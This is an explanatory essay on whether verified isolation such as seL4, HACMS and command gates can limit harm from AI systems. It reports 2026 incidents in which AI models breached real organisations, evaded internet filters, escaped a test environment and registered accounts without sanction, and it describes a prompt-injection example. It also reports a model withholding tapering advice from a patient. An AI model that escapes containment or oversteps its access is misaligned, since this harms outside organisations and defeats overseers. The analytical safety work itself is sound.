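The other attack used the camera's legitimate channel to the flight software. Boeing changed the camera software so that, in slave-to-sensor mode, it reported a fixed point on a mountain just outside the zone. The mode only works if the camera can send the flight software the location it is pointed at, so the flow policy had to allow the report. Checking the message's format would not have helped either, because false coordinates have the same format as true ones. The geofence stopped the attack by making the helicopter loiter before it reached the boundary.

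The on-ground check is needed because the flight software reacts less strongly on the ground than in the air, to keep the helicopter stable in both. If the software treats a flying helicopter as landed, the weak reactions can make it lose control, and if it treats a landed helicopter as flying, the helicopter can roll over. Boeing worked with Carnegie Mellon University and the company SpiralGen on code that determines whether the helicopter is on the ground. Their tools generate the code from a mathematical description through formally verified steps.

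This code never flew on the helicopter. Boeing tested it in a simulator because demonstrating a faulty version near the ground seemed an unnecessary risk, even with a safety pilot. The verified code handled a simulated attack that caused an arithmetic error. For the old version, the engineers assumed that an attack had succeeded and simulated the consequences, without building a real attack.

| Requirement | General or application-specific | Source | How the team checked it |
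| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The aircraft drops unauthenticated or malformed messages | Authentication is general; "well-formed" is specific | Known attacks, security principles and the message formats | Assurance case for the connections; existing cryptography |
| A valid message that arrives eventually reaches the motor controller | Mixed: delivery is general; the messages and destination are specific | The Air Team's requirement that authorised commands take effect | Proof, according to Fisher and colleagues |
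| A station can send only the commands its level permits | Specific | STANAG 4586, with Boeing's changes | AGREE proof about a simplified model |
| A request for control takes effect within 200 ms when the level is 3 | Specific | Boeing's requirements for the helicopter | AGREE proof about a simplified model |
| The helicopter stays inside the zone | Specific | Civil and military uses; the mission determines the zone | Proof of the software, according to Fisher and colleagues; flight demonstration |
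| The software correctly determines whether the helicopter is on the ground | Specific | The design of the flight controls | Verified code generation; simulation only |

### How isolation protected these components

These requirements are useful only if an attacker cannot change or bypass the software that enforces them. On the mission computer, seL4 prevented both. The authentication component, the LOI manager and the geofence ran outside the Linux partitions that held the old camera and data-recording software, so an attacker who controlled Linux could not edit the list of permitted messages or move the zone's boundary.

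Isolation was also a premise of the AGREE proofs, which assume that the software has no communication paths beyond those in the architecture model. Without that assumption, a program on Linux might bypass the LOI manager and send navigation commands straight to the flight program. Isolation, a general property of the kernel, therefore let the team prove an application requirement by modelling five components. The original mission software had about 87,000 lines of code, and the team could leave much of the camera software unchanged.

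The on-ground check had less protection than the geofence. According to Rockwell Collins, it was a library on the flight computer, which ran the commercial operating system VxWorks. It was part of the same program as the old C code for the innermost control loop, so a memory fault in that code could in principle have corrupted it. Fisher and colleagues write that seL4 protected both the check and the geofence from tampering, but it protected the check only indirectly, because outside communication had to go through the mission computer. Cofer and colleagues give this as their reason for accepting an unverified operating system on the flight computer.

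### What an authorised command can still do

The message requirements let an authorised user give any command, as the Air Team intended from the start. If an attacker takes over such a user's identity, Cofer and colleagues see no straightforward defence.

Suppose someone at a level 5 station orders the helicopter to fly into an occupied building inside the zone. The message is authentic and well-formed, and the station is authorized to send it. The liveness requirement guarantees that a valid order takes effect, so meeting it endangers the people in the building.

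The geofence would not stop the flight either. It restricts the helicopter to a two-dimensional zone, so it does not limit how low the helicopter flies, and it does not limit what the helicopter does there. When the software intervenes, it makes the helicopter loiter inside the boundary, even if people are underneath. Ruling out such harm would have taken a requirement about the people below, and the Air Team's requirements do not mention them.

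## The case that isolation limits the harm an AI system can do

An order to fly the helicopter into an occupied building can hurt the people inside only because a chain of channels leads to them, from the ground station through the onboard computers to the motors. If any link were missing, the order would hurt nobody, whatever the sender intended. People who think isolation limits harm apply the same reasoning to AI systems. They argue that engineers can protect people from an AI system by making sure that no chain of channels leads from it to those people, without having to give the system good intentions or understand how it works.

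### From noninterference to a limit on harm

Noninterference guarantees that what one partition observes does not depend on partitions that may not affect it. A version of the claim about harm follows from it. Let A be the partition in which the AI system runs. The unusual step is to treat a person's situation as another partition, P, whose state contains everything that matters to how well the person's life goes, such as their health, their savings and what they know. Suppose also that P can perform an action called look, which changes nothing and returns a complete description of that state. If the whole system satisfies the intransitive definition, then

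> output(run(s₀, α), look) = output(run(s₀, ipurge(α, P)), look)

for every sequence of actions α. Here ipurge deletes every action that had no permitted route to P, either directly or through other partitions.

Now suppose the flow policy contains no path from A to P. A missing arrow between the two would not be enough, since the AI could still reach the person through a third partition. With no path at all, ipurge deletes everything A does. A's actions also make no difference to which other actions it keeps, because A never joins the list of partitions that can reach P. Purging α therefore leaves the same sequence as purging α∖A, which is α with all of A's actions already removed. Applying the equation to both sequences gives

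> output(run(s₀, α), look) = output(run(s₀, α∖A), look)

The left side is the person's situation after everything that happened, and the right side is their situation if the AI had done nothing. Harm here means that the person is worse off in the first situation than in the second. The two situations are identical, so the AI has not harmed the person by acting.

The AI might also change what other people do. Suppose a nurse reads a report that A wrote and changes a patient's treatment. The nurse would have acted differently if the AI had stayed idle, so deleting A's actions and keeping hers would not show what would have happened without the AI. The policy excludes this case because the nurse would be a path from A to P. Under the policy, A cannot affect anyone who can affect P, so by the same theorem those people observe the same things whether or not the AI acts, and they make the same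 choices if their choices depend only on what they observe.

The derivation holds for every sequence of actions, whatever runs in A, so it covers a spreadsheet, a language model and a system far more capable than its builders. Testing cannot cover every sequence. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

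The derivation also does not need a definition of harm, which is hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about whether someone in a borderline case was harmed. An engineer can substitute something easier to measure, but a system that optimises hard for the substitute may satisfy it and still do harm. The derivation assumes only that harm consists in a difference between how things went and how they would have gone. Any measure W of how well off a person is gives two identical situations the same score, so nobody has to choose a particular measure.

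### Narrow channels

The same equation also proves that the AI cannot help the person. A system that cannot affect anybody is useless, so in practice the strict argument can cover only bystanders, and a weaker argument is needed for the people the system serves.

If every path from A to P runs through one channel, the person's situation can depend on the AI only through the messages which that channel carries. The AI can therefore do no more harm than the worst message sequence the channel allows:

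> harm to the person ≤ the largest value of W(situation with no messages) − W(situation after m), over all message sequences m that the channel allows

This limit also holds for any AI. But calculating it requires choosing W and knowing what each message does to the person, so the argument now needs a definition of harm and a model of the surroundings. That may be manageable if the channel is narrow enough. Judging two possible messages to a medical pump is much easier than judging everything an AI could do with a web browser.

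Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar approach to producing proofs, in which an AI agent is trained to interact only with a theorem prover and can only add to a library of formal facts. They conclude that such an agent would never encounter an action that meaningfully influences the real world. That goes slightly too far, because people would use the library, and the agent could influence them through its choice of which theorems to prove. However, it could not add a false theorem as long as the proof checker is correct. This trusted component can be as short as a few hundred lines of code.

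### What the derivation assumes

The derivation is valid, so any doubt is about its premises. One premise is that the model includes every route by which the AI could affect the person. seL4's theorems cover the channels in a model of one computer, and leave out timing and some other hardware effects. For this argument, the model also has to cover the rest of the world, including the people who read what the AI writes.

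Routes through people are the hardest to close. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, think it likely that highly capable AI systems will be able to manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail. In the derivation, an operator who reads the AI's output is a partition with an arrow from A. Everyone the operator can affect is then on a path from A, and that is a great many people if the operator has a telephone. An accurate flow policy would therefore include a path from almost any useful AI system to almost everyone.

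Dalrymple and colleagues make the premise an explicit requirement for any guarantee about an AI system. The model should include all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate them. For a flow policy, overestimating means drawing an arrow wherever there is doubt. This errs on the safe side because an extra arrow doesn't make the theorem false, but each one weakens it, so it protects fewer people. For people's behaviour, the paper suggests listing everything a person might do and checking the specification against all of it. This avoids having to predict the operator, but if the list includes "passes on whatever the AI asks", that entry has the same effect as an arrow.

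Even a small chance that the model is wrong matters over a long run. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, the guaranteed probability is only about 37 per cent. The true probability may be much higher, since a wrong model does not always lead to a violation.

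The derivation also assumes that the running system has the flow policy used in the proof. On the HACMS quadcopter, the CAmkES tool proved that the list of capabilities matched the engineers' diagram, and seL4's developers compute the flow policy from the authority each partition holds. Both methods cover only what is inside the computer. An AI company's flow policy also depends on firewalls, cloud accounts and contractors' machines, any of which may not be set up the way people in the company believe.

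Finally, the equation compares an AI that acts with an AI that stays idle, not with a world without AI. If a data centre takes a town's water whatever its computers are doing, the town may be worse off, but not because of any action by the AI.

### Putting a check on the channel

Most people who want provable limits on AI would allow some channels and have a trusted mechanism check what passes through them, rather than isolate the AI completely. Tegmark and Omohundro start close to the derivation, claiming that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. They want to put the checks on machines that act, using "provable contracts", their term for secure hardware that controls a device and allows an action only after checking that it complies with a formal specification. Their examples include a lock that opens only with the correct key, a plane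 that refuses to fly into buildings and a processor that runs only code carrying a proof of its own compliance.

They apply this to a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it by drone. The design software, the DNA synthesiser, the drone controls and the chips running the AI would each require a proof of safety, so a single working check could stop the attack. They would begin by securing nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. They would also avoid giving any small group of people the power to cause a catastrophe, in case those people were manipulated.

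Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this work can start before anyone can formally specify "Don't harm humans", beginning with properties that are easier to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. This is also the main practical argument for isolation. A proof that an AI system cannot reach a DNA synthesiser is useful even if nobody can define harm, because people already know they do not want the system to have unsupervised access to one.

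The two also argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling a powerful AI. Gödel proved that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, any safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find out how. This is right about a finite mathematical model, since in principle one could check every state. But the proof may be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one does not show that a violation exists. A property that holds in the model may also fail in the hardware. The argument does support having a proof, because without one nobody can rule out a violation.

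They mention seL4 only once, as an entire formal operating system with proofs of its properties, which people created "with gargantuan effort". They use it to argue that AI will have to write such proofs if the method is to spread. They do not use seL4's isolation theorems, although something like those theorems would have to hold inside their secure hardware to stop other software from bypassing the check. They come closer to isolation in a list of open problems, where they ask whether least privilege, the principle that every program should have only the access its task requires, could become a formal specification. seL4 can use capabilities to enforce whatever access an engineer grants, but it cannot determine how much access a task requires.

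Dalrymple and colleagues also put a check between the AI and the world. A verifier must establish that the system, or each of its outputs, satisfies a safety specification according to a world model, which is a mathematical description of how outputs affect the surroundings. They leave open how the AI is built and what other containment surrounds it. They rank world models by how much safety each would give if it worked, and they place highest the option of using no world model and a specification that holds in every possible world. Noninterference comes close to this for software because it covers every sequence of actions, although its proof still needs a model of the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues consider that degree of rigour possible for a system's sensors but not for social phenomena.

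For this reason, isolation is a smaller part of their scheme than of the derivation. They argue that, without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs, while people care about outcomes. In their example of an AI that manages a data centre, the separation between customers is part of the world model, so the proof assumes it, and a verified kernel could justify that assumption. They also describe deliberately conservative specifications, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety, such as the specification that the AI has no incentive to influence the outside world. Isolation is also conservative, but it concerns what the AI can do, which engineers can establish without examining its incentives. The paper's main text does not mention seL4 or HACMS.

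The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, funds a programme based on related ideas. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, says the original version of early 2024 aimed to show that the most advanced AI could deliver economic value in business-critical and safety-critical settings. ARIA (2025) later explained that it had planned to fund a dedicated machine-learning team, but now expected many of the capabilities that team would have developed to arrive soon anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists that technical area as cancelled.

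The thesis changed again in May 2026. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page describes a sharper focus on tools and on high-impact cybersecurity problems, in response to the rapid progress of AI. ARIA still intends to demonstrate the results in one or more critical fields, such as secure software and hardware, electricity grid balancing, supply chains or clinical trial design. The shift towards cybersecurity brings the programme closer to the work of HACMS. Many security requirements are general properties, while a specification for a clinical trial has to refer to patients.

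### A gate that ignores the model's reasons

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), two researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, make the proposal most like the HACMS mission computer in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. It concerns AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email and databases. They treat the model as untrusted, much as the Air Team treated Linux. The model may propose an action from a fixed list, and an ordinary program, which they call a command gate, decides whether to allow it. Labels record how sensitive each piece of data is, and one part of the system reads untrusted documents while another carries out the approved actions.

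Suppose a document contains hidden text that instructs the agent to email a secret key to an attacker. The model may obey and propose the email. However persuasive the hidden text is, the gate blocks the email because the policy forbids sending confidential data by email without an explicit release.

Bhattarai and Vu's theorem about the gate holds for any sequence of outputs from the model. If the authorisation program is correct and every action has to pass through it, then the agent cannot execute an action that the program denies. This is nearly true by definition, and the difficult part is showing that every action does pass through the gate. On a computer running seL4, the kernel's integrity theorem would supply much of the evidence for that. Bhattarai and Vu cite the 2009 seL4 paper twice in passing, once where they want to keep the trusted code small and once as an example of a boundary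 that software cannot cross, but they do not build on its theorems.

They also argue that training a model to ignore malicious instructions cannot replace the gate. They sketch a proof that if trusted instructions and untrusted text reach a model in one stream, with nothing outside the model to mark which is which, the model will treat some attacker's text as an instruction with a probability above zero. This is a weak conclusion, because language models usually choose words at random from a distribution that gives almost anything a small chance. But it is enough to support their point that training alone cannot give a guarantee.

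Bhattarai and Vu say the gate provides authorisation security, meaning that it prevents actions the policy forbids. They call this necessary but "not sufficient for overall safety", since someone allowed to send email can still send a harmful message.

Neither they nor Tegmark and Omohundro mention HACMS, although it offers some of the best experimental evidence for their approach. The Red Team attacked from inside the Linux partition, which resembles what the gate has to withstand, an untrusted part that already does whatever an adversary wants. The comparison is imperfect because the testers were people with limited time, and an AI system could make far more attempts.

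### Boundaries that were open in 2026

Two disclosures in 2026 show what happens when the flow policy a system enforces differs from the one people think it enforces. On 30 July, the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests in which they had to break into fictional targets and find a hidden piece of information. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had left the boundary between the test machines and the internet open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the test environment with it, knew this. The models had been told that there was no internet access.

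In the most serious incident, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to a breach. At that rate, about one in 23,500, any single test is unlikely to cause a breach, but a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect several. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

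With the boundary open, the outcome depended on what each model believed about its target and how it reacted. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 correctly considered that it might be on the real internet, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic thinks that newer models may respond better but warns against drawing firm conclusions from three separate incidents. A closed boundary would have protected all three organisations without anyone needing to know which model would stop.

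A verified kernel would probably not have closed the machines' connection to the internet, because the configured policy already allowed that flow, and a noninterference theorem for that policy would have been true throughout. The step before the theorem, computing the arrows from actual access, might have helped. Done for the whole test environment, it would have produced an arrow to the internet, which somebody could have compared with the claim in the instructions. Anthropic names careful validation of all internet access paths beforehand as one of the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

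On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a search-based training task was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent used a gap in the network filtering to ask a public chatbot questions. The report does not mention anyone being harmed. OpenAI stated that its safety case, the argument that the training was safe to run, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. An alert did reach a human reviewer, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. OpenAI stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

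OpenAI also noted that the reward signal, the score used to train the agent, already penalised this behaviour correctly, but the penalty did not prevent it. OpenAI has since added blocking controls at two independent layers, so a gap in one no longer leaves the route open. It paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further.

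Here too the running configuration allowed a flow that nobody had intended, and a proof about the kernel would not have changed that. A capability system might have made the mistake less likely. On seL4 an engineer has to grant all access explicitly, so a forgotten entry usually closes a route, whereas in a filter that blocks unwanted traffic it leaves one open. This advantage ends at the network, because if a partition needs a network connection, other equipment determines where the connection can lead, and seL4's theorems do not cover that equipment.

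A verified kernel would have had the best chance of helping in the incident that prompted Anthropic's review. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test environment's policy was closed, and the software enforcing it failed. Functional correctness rules out such flaws in a verified kernel, but the kernel would have helped only if the flaw lay in something it replaced or kept in a separate partition.

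No kernel could have helped in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that OpenAI described the same year, because GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, acted through internet access that the testers had deliberately switched on. The model used that access in ways that the institute considered unsanctioned, such as registering accounts with outside services. The network did not enforce the intended limit on what the model should do online.

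## The case that isolation says nothing about harm

In the AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model misbehaved through internet access the testers had deliberately given it. People who doubt that isolation bears on harm consider this typical. Every useful AI system has at least one permitted channel, and an isolation theorem does not restrict what the system sends through it.

### Swapping the program

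According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, seL4's integrity theorem holds "no matter what a component does", and noninterference is just as general.

The strongest argument against isolation as a protection from harm starts from the fact that the kernel proof holds for every program that could run in the AI's partition. An operator could replace a helpful program with a harmful one, and the system would still provably satisfy its flow policy.

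Probability gives the same result. Someone who wants to know whether the program is harmful can treat the theorem as evidence and apply Bayes' rule:

> P(harmful | T) = P(T | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(T)

T is true of every program, so P(T | harmful) and P(T) both equal 1, and by Bayes' theorem P(harmful | T) equals P(harmful). An operator who thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the program was harmful should still think so after reading the proof.

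A better theorem of the same kind would not help. To rule out h while allowing g, a specification must refer to some difference between them. If the two programs have the same permissions, they differ only in how they use those permissions and how that affects people. A specification that covers those differences is an application requirement. A kernel proof is reusable because it does not depend on what the software is for, so it cannot distinguish harmful software from harmless software.

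### Two assistants with one text channel

Suppose a hospital gives its patients a text assistant that runs in partition A. Patients use it through a chat window in partition W, and the pharmacy's records are in partition H. The flow policy is W → A and A → W, with no arrows to or from H.

A patient with rheumatoid arthritis asks how often to take their methotrexate tablets. People with this condition take the drug once a week, and taking the same dose every day can kill them. One version of the assistant answers "once a week" and the other answers "once a day". In both cases the sequence has three actions: the patient asks (w1), the assistant answers (a1) and the patient reads the answer (w2).

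The policy allows A to affect W, so when W is the observer, the intransitive purge keeps both w1 and a1. Both sides of the noninterference equation then use the same sequence and are equal. When H is the observer, the purge deletes everything, and H returns its initial record, as it does in the full run.

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | once a week | once a day |
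| Actions the purge deletes when W observes | none | none |
| Effect on the pharmacy's records | none | none |
| System satisfies the flow policy | yes | yes |
| Patient who follows the answer | takes the right dose | may die |

On seL4, the assistant's only authority over the window could be the right to send it messages. According to Klein and colleagues, a sender with this right can change only its own state, the receiver's message buffer and the state of the receiving thread. Both answers fit in the buffer, so the assistant could send either one.

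A rule against the second answer would have to refer to the patient as well as the drug, because some cancer treatments use daily methotrexate for a few days. The hospital could instead narrow the channel so that the window displays only schedules that a pharmacist has approved for that patient. Isolation would then stop the assistant from changing the approved schedules, but the protection against a fatal dose would come from the pharmacist.

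### Legitimate channels

Lampson described this gap in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), long before anyone proved a kernel correct. He considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, which he called a service, on confidential data. Even if the system prevented all unauthorised access, the service could injure the customer in two ways. It might leak the data to the program's owner, or it might "not perform as advertised". Lampson thought the second problem had no general technical solution short of certifying the program, so he set it aside and worked on leaks.

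He distinguished leaks through legitimate channels from leaks through covert ones. The bill is a legitimate channel because the service's owner has to see it, but a dishonest service could encode a few bits of the customer's data in the amount. The load that the service puts on the computer is a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information.

Lampson proposed blocking both with one principle, masking, under which the customer determines everything the service sends through such a channel. This can work for a bill if the owner publishes the prices and the customer calculates the total. Masking could not make the service's answers correct, because a patient would already have to know the correct answer to dictate it to the assistant. Lampson did not suggest masking answers, which go to the customer and so leak nothing.

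He also described confinement as a constraint on a program while it runs, "not an intrinsic property" of it. The swapping argument depends on the same fact, that confining a program does not change the program itself.

Lampson had reason to worry less about bad answers than about leaks, because a dissatisfied customer can use the incorrect output as evidence to claim compensation, whereas a leak usually leaves no trace. This does little to protect the patient, who would have to recognise the answer as wrong before following it.

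### How far a text channel reaches

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much AI systems can change people's views and behaviour using text alone. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuasion targets.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. The software then assigned them at random to a text conversation with a human persuader, with an AI persuader, or with an AI that discussed something neutral. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Participants then rated the proposal again, and the researchers measured persuasion as the shift in agreement compared with the neutral conversation.

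| Human persuaders | Shift produced by the humans (points) | Extra shift produced by AI (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laypeople chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Competitive debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The neutral conversations come close to a real version of the two assistants. ChatGPT-4o held these conversations and was also one of the models that tried to persuade people in the others. The chat window was the same, and the model's instructions determined whether people's opinions moved.

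In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers from a fundraising firm increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters, who by then had received about eight hours of coaching against it. A limit on how fast a partition may send text is a general property, so this is some evidence that such a property can weaken a program's influence without any check on what it writes. But the restricted AI still moved opinions by nearly 10 points, and the same limit would also slow a correct warning.

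Whether participants thought a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Lampson's customer can complain about a wrong answer only after noticing it, and these participants mostly did not notice false claims.

Persuasion is not in itself harmful. The study does not show that anyone ended up worse off, and a person who gave 20 pence to a children's charity may be glad of it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that conversations full of information could also leave people better informed, if the information is accurate. The study is relevant to isolation because one permitted channel was enough to measurably change what people thought and did. Whether such changes are good or bad depends on what the program argues for.

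The effects had also faded when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. In the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision. The participants were paid volunteers, and few people would spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a stranger unpaid. The study is much better evidence of the immediate effect of a text conversation than of its lasting influence.

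### Warnings that never arrive

A rule that only forbids influence cannot require help. Suppose the patient mentions a new prescription for trimethoprim, an antibiotic that can make methotrexate dangerously toxic. A third assistant correctly answers "once a week" but does not mention the antibiotic, and the system still satisfies the flow policy. If an engineer removed the arrow A → W, no assistant could give the warning.

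Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether a kernel could enforce safety in the way it enforces security. He concluded that a kernel can rigorously guarantee "that certain faults of commission will not occur", but this conclusion does not extend to faults of omission.

Whether a missing warning counts as harm depends on the comparison. The derivation of a limit on harm compares an AI that acts with one that stays idle, so by definition an AI that never acts cannot harm anyone. If a bedside monitor detects that a patient's heart has stopped but sounds no alarm, the patient is no worse off than with an idle monitor. Most people would still blame the monitor for the death, because they compare it with one that works. A theorem about isolation cannot use that comparison, because a description of a working monitor has to mention hearts and alarms, and the theorem mentions neither.

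The third assistant could do harm even by the stricter comparison. If it had stayed idle, the patient might have phoned a pharmacist and heard about the antibiotic.

Omissions are common in medical advice from AI systems. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on cases in which doctors had consulted specialists. Panels of physicians had rated 4,249 possible actions for their benefits and harms. Following a system's recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors.

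The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser that recommended nothing, and it had the potential for severe harm in 37 per cent of cases. A completely isolated AI system would get the same score, which is worse than that of any system tested. The scores are judgements of potential harm, not records of injured patients, and the 37 per cent assumes that nobody else supplies what the adviser leaves out.

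An omission can also depend on who asks. In one scenario from Gringras's *IatroBench* (2026), a patient who has taken a tranquilliser for three years has ten days of pills left and a six-week wait for a psychiatrist. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus warned against this and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription, but it refused all five times to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose. When the question appeared to come from a psychiatrist, the same model with the same settings gave a schedule all five times.

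Across the benchmark, all five models in the comparison gave patients less of the needed information than they gave doctors. The evidence on how much harm this does is weak. Gringras designed the scenarios to make caution conflict with helpfulness, AI models did most of the grading, and the two AI graders disagreed sharply about omissions. Some of the caution may have been right, because according to the benchmark's reference answer, ten days is too short for a safe reduction.

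Engineers do write specifications against omission, but they derive them from knowledge of a particular device. In their 1994 paper *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*, Knight and Wika developed Rushby's idea of a safety kernel for an experimental surgical device, which used external magnetic fields to move a small magnet through a patient's brain, and for a university's research reactor. They listed the ways each system could cause an accident and worked backwards to the failures that might lead to it, which produced 42 rules for the surgical device and at least 43 for the reactor.

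Some of the rules forbid an action, such as letting the total X-ray dose during an operation reach 100 millirem. Others require an action, such as cutting the current to the coils if the magnet moves faster than 2 millimetres per second, or adjusting one of the reactor's control rods at least once a second. A kernel can enforce both kinds of rule because it controls the devices and can act when the main software does not.

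Knight and Wika sorted the rules for both systems into the same 12 categories and found that they differed mostly in details. They hoped to build one reusable kernel that would take those details as parameters. This counts against a sharp division between general and specific rules, since the form of a safety rule may carry over from a reactor to an operating theatre. But the limits of 2 millimetres per second and 100 millirem come from knowing what injures a patient, and the rules can't protect anyone without such limits.

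### Whose interests the arrows serve

A flow policy specifies which partitions may affect which others, but not whom blocking a flow protects. A hospital can block the flow from its patients' records to an insurer's program, and a factory can block the flow from its pollution measurements to a program that would warn the neighbours. Both policies have the form A ↛ B, and the same theorem applies to both.

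In Lampson's example, the customer and the owner of the service have conflicting interests. The customer wants to keep data from the owner, and the owner may want to keep the service's code from the customer. Lampson mentions both wishes but considers only the customer's. He had to choose whose wishes to protect before he could state the problem, and a different choice would have led to different rules.

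People the policy leaves out, such as those on the ground below the HACMS helicopter, have no protection of their own. The derivation of a limit on harm solves this in principle by giving the person a partition. Someone still has to decide which people get a partition and what to do when protecting one of them exposes another to harm.

### Critics of formal verification for AI safety

Other critics question the broader idea that mathematical proof can make AI safe at all. Most of them accept proofs about software but doubt that such proofs can be extended to events in the world.

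For example, engineers used a formal tool to check the design of a computer that helped NASA's Perseverance rover navigate. The tool could show that the design had no internal errors for any valid input, but not that the rover would land safely on Mars in 2021, which also depended on the hardware and on conditions there.

Biology is harder still. To prove a DNA synthesiser safe, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, engineers might have to predict precisely what an unfamiliar virus will do to a person. That could require a model of the whole body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of a single cell that had been engineered to be simple. Cruder checks are possible without a model of the body. For example, a synthesiser can block sequences from a list of known pathogens, though the list will not include a virus that nobody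 has seen.

For systems that learn from data, writing the specification may be the main obstacle. *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, gives the example of a partly self-driving car. Its designers may not know how many other road users there will be or how they will behave, and tasks such as recognising objects may be impossible to specify formally. "The camera software cannot write to the brake controller's memory" is easy to state, but nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Seshia later proposed guaranteed safe AI with Dalrymple and colleagues, so he evidently thinks the problem is worth working on.

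Hatfield-Dodds (2024) took a similar middle position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk in which he spoke only for himself. He likes formal verification and wants researchers to pursue it among other methods, but thinks many papers "substantially over-claim" what it can do for AI safety.

More recent statements mostly agree. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists proofs about containment measures among the promising uses of formal methods, but concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic tools for translating ordinary language into formal specifications usually produce well-formed ones. But these specifications often do not mean what the person intended, in which case proving that a system meets them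 creates false confidence.

*Containment Verification* (2026) reports a related failure in its own method, which proves limits on the actions an AI agent can take. A proof can succeed because one of its safety conditions never applies, and the paper's automatic checks did not catch this. The method also covers only properties that engineers can state in terms of the agent's defined actions and the system's state, so it cannot cover whether advice is medically sound unless someone adds the medical facts.

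### Replies

The people who built and used seL4 would accept most of these criticisms. The seL4 Foundation warns that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties do not capture. Nobody in HACMS claimed that isolation would make software do good, and the Air Team wrote separate requirements for authentication and the geofence. The criticisms are still useful, because some users of the HACMS tools overestimated what the tools guaranteed, but they apply more to readers of the proofs than to the people who wrote them.

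The swapping argument also proves less than its conclusion requires. It shows that the theorem is no evidence about which program is running, which leaves open how much damage a harmful program could do. The expected harm from a program is roughly

> probability that the program is harmful × harm that a harmful program could cause

The calculation with Bayes' rule shows that the proof leaves the first factor unchanged, but a missing arrow can reduce the second factor. With write access to H, the second assistant could change the methotrexate schedule in every patient's record. Without that access, it endangers only patients who ask it a question and follow the answer. A speed limiter on a van works the same way for careful and reckless drivers, but it still reduces the damage reckless drivers do.

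People can decide that a chat assistant should not edit prescriptions, or who should have access to a DNA synthesiser, without defining harm. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends formal verification for this reason. It accepts that verification cannot remove every risk, but argues that securing whatever engineers can formally define leaves an AI agent much less to exploit. The subtitle of *Containment Verification* presents "guarantees independent of alignment" as an advantage, meaning guarantees that hold whether or not an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended. Such guarantees are useful if nobody can yet tell a well-intentioned system from a deceptive one.

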